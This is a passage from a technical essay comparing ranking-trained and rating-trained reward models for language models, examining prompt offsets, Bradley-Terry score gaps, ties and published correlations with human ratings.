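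How much an offset lowers the pooled correlation depends on how much the human ratings vary between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for 26% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings but almost none of it in HelpSteer2's. If the average human rating is the same for every prompt, the formula for the pooled correlation in the previous section reduces to r_within × √W_m, where W_m is the share of the model's variance that lies within prompts. A model with a within-prompt correlation of 0.8 and half its variance between prompts would then have a pooled correlation of 0.57. On such data, the regression loss trains a model to give every prompt about the same average score, while the ranking loss doesn't constrain the averages.

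### Why the offsets need not be random

Even when the loss leaves the offsets free, they aren't random, because the network computes every score from the same parameters. Features it learns from comparisons within prompts therefore also affect each prompt's average score. Suppose people consistently choose the response with fewer factual errors, and the network learns to subtract a point for each error. If two responses to an easy question contain zero and one errors, and two responses to a hard question contain two and three, the first two score 0 and −1 and the other two score −2 and −3. The easy question correctly gets the higher average, even though no annotator compared answers across the two questions.

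The same mechanism can produce harmful offsets. If people tend to choose longer responses and the network learns to add a point per hundred words, two 500-word essays answering one prompt will outscore two excellent one-line definitions answering another by about five points. The preference for length may have been reasonable within each prompt, but it isn't evidence of whether an essay deserves a higher rating than a definition.

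In the final linear layer, the gradient for a feature's weight is proportional to the difference in that feature between the two responses being compared. A feature that encodes only the prompt's topic has the same value for both responses, so training on comparisons leaves its weight at its initial value.

Released scorers' offsets appear to be partly informative. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the scorers' prompt averages correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 with the human averages. The strength of this correlation can have a large effect on the pooled correlation. Suppose a model's scores have a within-prompt correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, and that half the variance in the model's scores and 26% of the variance in the human ratings is between prompts. The pooled correlation is then 0.67 if the prompt averages correlate at 0.5, and 0.49 if they don't correlate.

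Rating-trained models can have offsets too. Their loss penalises wrong averages on the training prompts, but a model can still score all the responses to a new prompt too high, or all of them too low. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found excess variation between prompts in released models of both kinds.

The rewards for each prompt x can shift by their own offset c(x) because annotators compare responses only within a prompt. If an annotator compares a response to prompt x₁ with a response to prompt x₂, the offsets change the reward gap by c(x₁) − c(x₂), so they affect the Bradley-Terry loss. Enough comparisons of this kind would leave only one constant free for the entire dataset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true reward up to such a constant,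 in a setup where the two responses can come from different prompts.

The paper also argues that such comparisons can be easier to label, because two responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two responses to one prompt. This assumes that people can judge all responses on a common scale, but an annotator may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of tax advice. The paper's experiments used a reward model in place of human annotators, so they did not test this assumption.

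Mapping the scores onto a fixed scale doesn't remove offsets either. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to the unknown offset. For example, the sigmoid turns scores of 0.5 and −0.5 into 0.62 and 0.38. If an offset of 4 is added to both scores, the results are 0.99 and 0.97, and the two responses look almost equally good. The paper subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the transformation. This cancels the offset, along with any useful information it contained.

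### What the gap between two scores measures

Even without offsets, the distances between a ranking-trained model's scores may not match the distances between human ratings. If a share p of people prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair is lowest when

gap = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For a reward model trained on rankings, the best gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. This gap measures how consistently people prefer a response, not how much better they think it is. If 90% of people prefer one response to another, the best gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, whether the other response contains a typo or a false claim. On a rating scale, the typo might lower the rating by a fraction of a point and the false claim by three points.

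Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make this objection with a starker pair of cases. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling error over the same text with one, and accurate health information over dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same size.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference in quality that people perceive varies according to a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, centred on the true difference. The gap between two rewards is then the true difference divided by the spread of the distribution. If the spread is the same for every pair, larger differences produce more consistent choices, and the gap is proportional to the difference in quality. But the spread probably varies, because almost everyone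 notices a typo, which makes a small difference, while many readers miss a false claim, which makes a large one. A difference of 0.1 with a spread of 0.0455 and a difference of 2 with a spread of 0.91 both produce a 90% preference, and therefore the same gap.

Whitfill and Slocum tested the idea by asking five people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, the responses to a question about common data structures were a full answer and the error message "#NAME?", and replacing the error with the answer was worth 6.34 on their scale. Replacing an accurate answer about the nuclear family with a more formal and informative one, also accurate, was worth only 0.13.

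In their strongest result, a model trained on these values predicted the values of held-out pairs with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on plain choices. Part of that advantage may come from the difference in units, since the Bradley-Terry loss fits log-odds rather than amounts of money. They also observe that the values have a more peaked distribution than the logistic, which they count as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This is less convincing, because the model assumes logistic noise around each pair's own difference and makes no assumption about how the differences vary from pair to pair.

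Averaging over people with different tastes can even reverse the order of two responses. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) points out that when preferences are evenly split, the Bradley-Terry model gives both responses the same score. Suppose five people rate response A 3 and response B 2, while five others rate A 0 and B 4. The votes are tied, but B's average rating is 3.0 and A's is 1.5. If one person moves from the second group to the first, A wins the vote six to four and its Bradley-Terry score is 0.41 higher than B's, although B still has the higher average rating, 2.8 against 1.8.

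Near-unanimous preferences cause a different problem, because small errors in the estimated share become large errors in the gap:

| Share who prefer the response | Best gap | Increase in the gap if the share rises by half a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.06 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.70 |

When people prefer one response to another 100% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. For this reason, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, suggest comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that a model with noisy choices can approach perfectly consistent ones by scaling up its rewards. Scaling all scores equally would not affect their correlation with human scores, but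 the correlation falls when some gaps grow much more than others.

Whitfill and Slocum point out that a dataset usually contains just one comparison for each pair, so every label looks unanimous. The model learns moderate score gaps only because similar pairs have conflicting labels. The size of a gap therefore partly reflects how reliably the winning response's features predict choices in other pairs. Prominent formatting that wins almost every time can produce a larger gap than a subtle error that annotators often miss.

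Stretching the scores unevenly can lower Pearson's correlation within a prompt only to a limited extent if their order stays correct. Suppose people rate four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 99.9% of them prefer the second to the first, but only 60% prefer the third to the second and the fourth to the third. The best Bradley-Terry scores are 0, 6.9, 7.3 and 7.7. Spearman's correlation with the ratings is 1 and Pearson's is 0.83. With four evenly spaced ratings, Pearson's correlation can't fall below 0.77 if the scores are in the correct order. A very low correlation in such a group therefore means that the order is wrong too.

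A rating-trained model avoids this mismatch because it learns the distances between responses from the ratings. Those distances may not measure quality accurately either. Whitfill and Slocum note that a response rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times worse than one rated 5. But a test of agreement with human ratings uses the same scale, so a rating-trained model benefits from reproducing the scale's distortions.

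Developers can also add information about distance to the ranking loss. One method subtracts a margin from the gap before applying the sigmoid, so a pair with a larger margin needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calculates the margin from how likely the model itself is to write each response. For chatbots that play characters, it reports a 13% improvement in ranking over the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. That result doesn't show whether the distances match human ratings better. Neither margins nor payment values would fix prompt offsets, because both describe the difference between two responses to the same prompt.

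### Several qualities in one number

A single score can't match ratings of several different qualities perfectly, as the previous section showed, and this limit has nothing to do with ranking. Suppose the ideal overall score is

overall = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × style,

where correctness and style are independent and vary equally. If each has a variance of 1, the overall score has a variance of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Its correlation with correctness is 0.8 / √0.68 = 0.97, and its correlation with style is 0.2 / √0.68 = 0.24.

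The squares of the two correlations add up to 1, so a model can correlate better with one quality only by correlating worse with the other. Weighting the qualities equally would make both correlations 0.71 and raise their average from 0.61, but the score would then be a worse measure of overall quality. A regression model with a single output has the same limit. Separate attribute heads remove this limit if each head learns from labels for its own quality, whether those labels are ratings or comparisons.

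The example assumes that the weights never change, but people may care more about correctness in a medical answer and more about style in a poem. If the weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style on half the prompts, and the reverse on the other half, a model that gives the ideal overall score on every prompt correlates at 0.61 with each quality.

Comparisons make it harder to learn how much weight each quality should get. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bradley-Terry training as compressing many qualities into one number without recording which quality decided each choice. If the preferred responses in a dataset are often detailed or polite, the model may give those features too much weight on prompts where they don't matter. Zhao's example is a pair of medical answers in which the chosen one is more cautious and the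 rejected one is shorter but leaves out an essential caveat. The label doesn't show how much the annotator valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the same person would choose.

The choice of training pairs also affects what a model learns. If both responses in most pairs are factually correct, the comparisons contain little information about how much correctness counts. Zhao warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse preferences about format but not subtle differences in truthfulness.

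A single overall rating has some of the same ambiguity, since you can't tell from a 2 what was wrong with the response. To find out whether a model's score weights qualities badly or is just limited by being a single number, researchers can compare how strongly the score correlates with each quality to how strongly people's own overall ratings do.

### Forced choices and dropped ties

Many comparison datasets don't let annotators call two responses equal. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from a widely used Anthropic dataset. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The dataset records the first as the winner.

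Earlier researchers had trained ten reward models on this dataset. For the running example, the models' average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Individual models scored the responses differently, but some favored one and some the other, so the gaps almost cancelled out. A person using a five-point scale might well give both responses the same rating, and any gap between a model's scores would then count as error.

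The effect of forced choices depends on how annotators decide when they see no difference. Liu and colleagues analyse the case where they choose at random. They use an extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which the probability that A wins outright is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the true gap in A's favor. The number θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. If annotators split the ties evenly, the learned gap is always closer to zero than the true one.

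Developers can instead let annotators report ties and then leave those pairs out of training. In the same model, this has the opposite effect. The table shows the best Bradley-Terry gaps for θ = 2, with unlimited data:

| True gap | Probability of a tie | Gap learned when annotators break ties at random | Gap learned when developers drop ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
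| 1 | 27% | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 7% | 2.80 | 3.62 |

With unlimited data, both methods give equally good responses the same score. Real training data usually has one label per pair, and the label always marks one response as better. When the two scores are equal, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes them apart with a derivative of magnitude 0.5, much larger than for a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. If the labels are random, the pushes on similar pairs tend to cancel, but a large network can still fit some of the noise.

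People may also break ties in a consistent way. If annotators see no difference in quality but pick the longer response 80% of the time, the reward gap that best fits their choices is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model then separates these responses as strongly as a pair in which 80% of people pick the same response because they think it is better. More data would only make the model learn the preference for length more precisely.

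Some of these separations may be correct, since responses with equal ratings can still differ in quality, as they did in HelpSteer2-Preference. A ranking-trained model that learns such differences may judge quality better and still agree less with the ratings.

Dropping ties can remove a lot of data. HelpSteer2's training set has 10,160 prompts with two responses each, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some of their models on only the 6,667 untied pairs, so about a third of the pairs were ties. The ties would have taught the model to give equally rated responses similar scores. A model trained on ratings can use all of them, because two responses that both received a 3 have the same target.

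Ranking losses can also include ties. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a simple method that counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The loss on a tied pair is then lowest, at 0.693, when the reward gap is zero, and rises to 1.127 at a gap of 2. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses models that treat a tie as a separate outcome, most likely when the gap is small. This source of disagreement therefore comes from how developers collect and filter comparisons, and they can reduce it without switching to ratings. Like the ordinary ranking loss, these versions depend only on the gap, so they do not constrain prompt offsets.

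### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that the values of the scores often don't matter. Developers use a reward model to find better responses, so in their view it only needs to put responses in the right order. If r is the true quality and r̂ is the model's score, they require that for any two responses, each taken with its prompt,

(r̂₁ − r̂₂) × (r₁ − r₂) > 0.

The product is positive when the model gives a higher score to the response with higher true quality. If this holds for every pair, the scores are an increasing function of true quality, and any increasing function meets this condition. A model that returned the cube of the true quality would meet it, even though the differences between its scores would be badly distorted.

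A poor correlation with human scores need not matter when a reward model is used to choose among several responses to one prompt. An increasing transformation of the scores never changes which response scores highest, and neither does a prompt offset, since every candidate receives the same one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy is always optimal for this purpose.

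But Sun and colleagues' condition is stronger than this task needs and stronger than ordinary ranking training provides. It also applies to comparisons between responses to different prompts, so the three-prompt example in the previous section fails it despite perfect order within each prompt. Their experiments tested reward models by selecting among responses to the same prompt, which can't reveal such failures.

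Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, as well as their order. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, with a penalty weight of β. Zhao derives the best possible result of this training, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. If two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, a score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73% of their combined probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Stretching the scores therefore changes the trained model without changing the order of the scores. A prompt offset has no effect on this ideal result, because it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor.

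The distances between scores also affect how fast training goes. Razin and colleagues took a reward that they treated as the truth, compressed the differences between responses while keeping their order, and used the result to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The compressed reward had 100% pairwise accuracy, but it improved the true reward much more slowly than learned reward models with accuracies of about 59% to 66% on the language model's own responses. The learned models' scores varied more between likely responses, which gives the training algorithm a stronger signal. The true reward in this experiment was itself another reward model. The advantage of the inaccurate models also may not last, because with enough training on them, the true reward levelled off earlier and could fall.

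Knowing the order of responses within each prompt is also not enough to choose the best model when improving one response makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two language models. The first fixes a medical error, which is worth 100 points, and the second makes improvements worth 0.2 points on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more valuable. They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons within prompts can always find the best model in such cases.

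Trade-offs of this kind occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model directly on comparisons and tracked its loss on 100 held-out examples. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it started.

Sun and colleagues' condition also helps separate errors developers can easily correct from those they can't. If scores ordered responses correctly across all prompts, their Spearman correlation with true quality would be 1, and developers could convert scores into ratings by fitting a single curve to a sample of rated responses. Prompt offsets make this impossible because two responses with the same score may deserve ratings of 1 and 4 if they answer different prompts, and any curve based on the score alone gives them the same rating.

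## How well do ranking-trained models match human ratings in practice?

In published tests, correlations between ranking-trained models' scores and human ratings range from slightly below zero to 0.76. Both extremes come from one experiment, which trained four models with the same architecture and loss on different comparisons. Later tests on chatbot responses found mostly weaker correlations, although some of the lowest figures result from how the researchers selected the responses.

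### Summaries: the training pairs matter

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Where several annotators judged the same pair, the split in their votes shows how clear the choice was. Two summaries of a question about a road trip across the United States received 11 votes each, while one summary of a post about dating a married man beat another by 22 votes to 0.

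Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons from these pairs. One held the pairs with the highest agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a balanced mix of agreement levels, and one a random sample. They trained a language model with 13 billion parameters on each set, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The four reward models scored the news summaries in SummEval. The table shows Kendall's correlation between their scores and the experts' ratings, and the same figures for ROUGE-1, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

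| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

This result is favourable for ranking. Three of the four models agreed with the experts better on average than ROUGE-1 did, although they were trained without ratings and on Reddit posts rather than news. On consistency, however, the mixed-agreement model scored 0.35, below ROUGE-1's 0.53, and only the high-agreement model beat the 0.71 that Fabbri and colleagues found for ROUGE-3. Gooding and Mansoor's claim that their reward models outperform all the metrics Fabbri and colleagues tested is therefore not true for every quality.

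Gooding and Mansoor don't state whether they correlated scores for individual summaries or each system's average. They compare their figures with Fabbri and colleagues' system-level correlations, so theirs are probably system-level too. The system level is the easiest for a ranking-trained model, because prompt offsets and much of the error in individual scores cancel out. At that level, a Kendall correlation of 0.74 would mean the model orders about 87% of system pairs as the experts do.

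If the correlations are between 16 systems, scores unrelated to the ratings would give a Kendall correlation beyond ±0.36 about one time in twenty. The −0.13 for coherence could therefore be due to chance. It shows that the low-agreement model learned little about coherence, not that it scores incoherent summaries higher. This makes sense, since its labels were close to random.

The choice of pairs also affected which quality the scores tracked. The model trained on mixed-agreement pairs matched the relevance ratings best, while the one trained on high-agreement pairs matched the consistency ratings best. One plausible reason is that annotators agree most when one summary has an obvious fault. A model would then learn to detect faults from high-agreement pairs, and learn from pairs closer in quality which content belongs in a summary and how to organise it. Gooding and Mansoor warn that a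 model trained only on high-agreement pairs may learn superficial characteristics.

Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though. Gooding and Mansoor note that the random sample had nearly the same distribution of agreement as the mixed set, yet the correlation with consistency was 0.69 for the model trained on the random sample and 0.35 for the one trained on the mixed set. Other features of the pairs may matter, and so may noise. The mixed-agreement model's correlation rose from 0.22 at an earlier point in training to 0.35 in its most accurate version, with no change in the data.

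The experiment also shows that higher pairwise accuracy does not always mean closer agreement with ratings. The mixed-agreement model was the most accurate of the four on 1,267 held-out comparisons, but the random-sample model had a higher average correlation with the experts' ratings. Its advantage was largest on consistency.

### Open-ended prompts: six released models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of human ratings for *Artificial Hivemind*, using prompts with many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each of 50 prompts, they pooled the outputs of many language models, sorted them into 15 clusters of similar responses and took one response from each cluster. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality, which gave 18,750 ratings. They also formed ten pairs of responses per prompt and collected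 25 preferences for each pair, 12,500 in all. Annotators could choose a strong or weak preference, or mark the two responses as similar.

The researchers tested six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench and four LLM judges, made by giving two sets of instructions each to GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned for evaluation. They also tested 56 ordinary language models by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. Lower perplexity gives a response a higher score.

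For the ratings, the paper correlated each model's scores with the average human ratings of all 750 responses at once, so prompt offsets can affect these pooled correlations. For the pairs, it correlated the difference between the model's two scores with the strength of people's preference. The coefficients are labeled as Spearman's in the paper's tables but as Pearson's in its text.

| Model | All 750 responses | 598 responses without extreme ratings | 95% most similar pairs | 60% most similar pairs |
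|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM (70 billion) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 (27 billion) | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| QRM (27 billion) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Skywork, first version (27 billion) | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron (70 billion) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o as LLM judge, overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

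On all 750 responses, the six reward models averaged 0.330, the four judges 0.305 and the 56 perplexity scores 0.361. The best reward model, Tulu 3, did better than every perplexity score, but on average the reward models did worse than perplexity, which involves no human judgments of quality.

Rater noise can't explain correlations this low. Even if a single rating had a reliability of only 0.10, a model could still reach a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 25 ratings.

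Prompt offsets don't explain most of the mismatch either. If they were the main problem, the reward models would agree better with people on pairs, where offsets cancel. Only Nemotron did. Its correlation rose from 0.08 on all responses to 0.16 on all 500 pairs, as expected if offsets had lowered its pooled figure. Tulu 3 fell from 0.46 to 0.40, INF-ORM from 0.40 to 0.25 and QRM from 0.33 to 0.05. These models had trouble telling apart two responses to the same prompt, which is the task that training on comparisons should prepare them for. The human preferences were somewhat predictable, since perplexity scores correlated with them at 0.31 to 0.46.

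The ranking loss alone can't explain the low figures either, because two of the six models, QRM and Nemotron, learned partly from ratings. The other four, Tulu 3, INF-ORM and the two Skywork models, used ranking losses. A ranking-trained model came first and a partly rating-trained one came last. This doesn't support the claim that training on ratings is better, but it doesn't show that ranking is better, since the models also differ in size (Tulu 3 is the smallest), training data and starting point.

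The criterion each model learned to score by probably matters more. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 when it was prompted to judge overall quality, as the annotators were, but at only 0.33 when it was prompted to judge helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Reward models don't receive such instructions, and their scores for a metaphor about time also depend on what their training data rewarded, such as a correct program or a safe refusal.

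### Responses of similar quality

Jiang and colleagues instead emphasise that agreement with people fell for language models, reward models and judges alike when they kept only responses of similar quality. They expected this because models usually train on responses that differ clearly. They conclude that models need to make finer distinctions, but part of the fall would happen with any model.

Suppose a model's score is the human rating plus some error. If the ratings run from 1 to 5, the errors change the order of the responses slightly. If we keep only responses rated between 3 and 4, the errors stay the same size but the ratings differ much less. The correlation between scores and ratings therefore falls, even though each score is as accurate as before.

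A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If r is the correlation in the full set, and u is the standard deviation of the human ratings in the smaller set divided by their standard deviation in the full set, then

r_narrow = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

For example, halving the spread of the ratings lowers a correlation of 0.33 to 0.17. The formula assumes that scores rise linearly with ratings and that errors are equally large at every quality level.

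We can test this on several sets of similar responses. For one set, Jiang and colleagues dropped responses with unusually high or low average ratings, which left 598. The reward models' average correlation fell from 0.330 to 0.21. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, cutting a fifth of them from the ends reduces the standard deviation by about a third, to u = 0.66. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.22, so the narrower range accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall.

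In another method, they sorted the responses by rating and kept the narrowest window that held a given share of them. They did this across all prompts together and separately for each prompt. The table shows the reward models' average correlations beside the correlations the formula predicts for a window across all prompts, again assuming a bell curve.

| Share of responses kept | u | Predicted from the narrower range | Observed, one window across all prompts | Observed, a separate window for each prompt |
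|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The predictions are close to the observed values, and the differences are no larger than we would expect by chance in samples of this size. A model that judged similar responses as accurately as all others would show about the same fall, so the result isn't evidence of a special weakness on similar responses. Still, within a set of similar responses, the scores do little to predict which response people rated higher.

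In the last column, 40% of the responses to each prompt are kept. These six responses have nearly equal ratings, yet the correlation falls only from 0.330 to 0.30. The selection removed most of the variation in ratings within prompts, so most of the remaining variation must lie between prompts. A good part of the reward models' pooled agreement therefore comes from giving higher scores on prompts whose responses people rated highly overall, and much less comes from picking the better response to a given prompt. This fits the weak results on pairs. It also means that these models' prompt offsets are partly informative, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found on HelpSteer.

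Jiang and colleagues report a similar fall on responses that divided the annotators, but the result depends on how they measured disagreement. One of their measures is entropy, which is highest when ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Among the 120 responses with the highest entropy, the reward models' average correlation was 0.29, and among the top 30 it was −0.07. When they instead ranked responses by the share of annotators who didn't choose the most common rating, the figures were 0.36 and 0.38, slightly higher than for the full set.

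The responses with the highest entropy also have average ratings in a narrow range near the middle, because a response can only average close to 1 or 5 if nearly everyone gives it the same rating. And with 30 responses, a correlation of −0.07 could easily arise by chance even if the model's true correlation were 0.2 or 0.3.

### Equally good answers with different scores

Jiang and colleagues worry that reward models give very different scores to responses that people consider equally good, so that training pushes a language model towards one of them. Correlations can't test this because they don't depend on the scale of the scores. A direct test has to compare the score gaps between equally good responses with those between good and bad ones.

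*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models on the "Ties" subset of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one or more correct responses and at least three incorrect ones. For a prompt such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", a good reward model would give "red" and "green" similar scores and score both well above "brown". The experiment rescales each model's scores within each prompt, so that models with different score ranges can be compared, and then treats differences below 0.10 as ties.

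All four reward models tested were oversensitive, meaning they separated responses they should have treated as equal. For every model, grouping nearby scores into clusters improved the balance between separating good answers from bad ones and keeping equally good ones together. One of the four, ArmoRM, has attribute heads trained on absolute ratings, so training on ratings doesn't prevent the problem. The result depends on the tolerance, and *Discretizing Reward Models* notes that the right tolerance depends on how reinforcement learning uses the scores.

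Rescaling within each prompt removes both the offset and the original spread of the scores. The experiment therefore tests whether the gaps between a model's scores for the same prompt are sensible relative to each other. It can't show whether a one-point gap means the same thing on two different prompts, which a comparison with human ratings requires.

### Small models trained on human labels

Before large language models became common judges, researchers trained small metrics to predict human ratings for a single task. Gehrmann compared these metrics with newer methods in two experiments.

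Gehrmann first used pairs of translations from a multilingual version of RewardBench. The task is to identify which translation human evaluators rated higher, and the harder half of the data contains pairs with similar human scores. Gehrmann compared the pairwise accuracy of CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters trained on human ratings of translations, with that of the two best language models on the benchmark, GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse.

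| Translation direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| Average | 68% | 72% | 72% |

Gehrmann stresses that a metric as small and old as CometKiwi won on translations into Chinese, and argues that the more sophisticated methods the benchmark's creators called for already exist. But CometKiwi lost both comparisons on translations into English, and its 59% on translations from Chinese is much closer to guessing than GPT-4o's 77%.

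The accuracies are all whole percentages, which is consistent with about a hundred pairs per translation direction. If so, the six-point lead for translation into Chinese could easily be due to chance, but the eighteen-point deficit for translation into English probably isn't. The experiment still shows that a model trained on ratings can rank difficult pairs well in some languages.

The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a dataset with more than 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave several language models the same instructions as the annotators for one of its questions, whether the article supports what the summary states. On 7,793 summaries, the models' yes-or-no answers had Pearson correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with the human labels. A model fine-tuned on SEAHORSE's labels reached 0.59. These are pooled correlations for single summaries, a harder test than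 the system-level one that Gooding and Mansoor probably used.

A model trained on labels from the same annotators has an advantage because it can learn their habits as well as better judgment. The language models agreed with the human labels 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (73%). Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time. They seem to share a standard that differs somewhat from the annotators'. Gehrmann lists annotation artifacts (accidental patterns in how people labelled the data) as one possible reason for the dedicated model's lead.

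Neither experiment is a controlled comparison of training objectives. The small metrics were trained on human labels for the task being tested, while their competitors were prompted general language models, not reward models trained on comparisons. The metrics' successes could therefore come from the type of label, from training on the right task, or from both. Their failures are just as hard to explain, because model size could also be a factor: CometKiwi has a small fraction of its competitors' parameters.

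### One reward model for each quality

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) uses human labels to train a separate reward model for each of three qualities of feedback on short stories. These models are trained on ratings, so they provide a baseline for ranking-trained models. The priority model scores whether the feedback addresses the story's most important problem, the specificity model scores whether it fits this story and not just any story, and the actionability model scores whether following the advice would improve the story.

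The training data contained 1,920 pieces of feedback that eight language models had written and people had rated. The feedback was about stories, many of which had deliberate faults, such as two sentences in the wrong order or a missing sentence. Each reward model is a small language model with a single output that predicts the human rating. On feedback from the same collection, the pooled Pearson correlations between the models' predictions and the human ratings were 0.54 for priority, 0.87 for specificity and 0.65 for actionability.

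The three models' scores were also on the right scale. If a model's predictions have the correct average and the right spread, its squared correlation with the human ratings equals the percentage by which it reduces squared error compared with always guessing the average rating. For these models, the reductions would be 29%, 75% and 42%, and the actual reductions were 28%, 74% and 42%.

The correlations were lower on new feedback. Five people with experience in writing or editing rated 600 texts, some of them about stories from other collections. The specificity model's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.53, and the actionability model's at 0.42. The average of the three models' scores correlated at 0.43 with the ratings of how constructive the feedback was overall. The human ratings on each criterion correlated most strongly with the scores of the model trained for it, so the three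 models had learned different qualities and not just a general impression.

Several things besides poor generalisation could have lowered these figures. Nearly all the new feedback was specific (each system averaged between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5), and this narrower range would reduce the correlation for specificity, as in *Artificial Hivemind*. Half of the texts also came from language models that Stahl and colleagues had trained to get high scores from these reward models. Such training pushes the scores towards the top of the scale, where they distinguish less between texts, and it favours any feature that the reward models overvalue.

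The raters also disagreed considerably. Their Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 implies that a model's scores could correlate at most about 0.56 with a single person's ratings and about 0.83 with the average of all five. The specificity model's correlation of 0.53 would be close to the first limit and well below the second.

On the same texts, a majority vote of three large language models correlated less well with human ratings than the small reward models did, at 0.38 against 0.53 for specificity, 0.23 against 0.42 for actionability, and 0.38 against 0.43 for overall constructiveness. Stahl and colleagues take this as support for replacing LLM judges with trained reward models. But the comparison favors the reward models, because each predicts one criterion on a rating scale, while the judges only chose which of two pieces of feedback was better overall. An overall choice can't separate specificity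 from actionability, and the human raters' scores for those two criteria had a Kendall correlation of only 0.21.

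## Which objective does better on the same data?

Comparing released reward models can't show which objective does better, because the models also differ in training data, base model and labels, and any of these can matter more than the loss. Wang and colleagues report that 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models got more than 80% of RewardBench's hardest chat questions right after training on HelpSteer2, but no more than 60% after training on any of three other human-labelled datasets. They also report that moving nearly the same regression recipe from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised the overall RewardBench score from 88.8 to 92.4.

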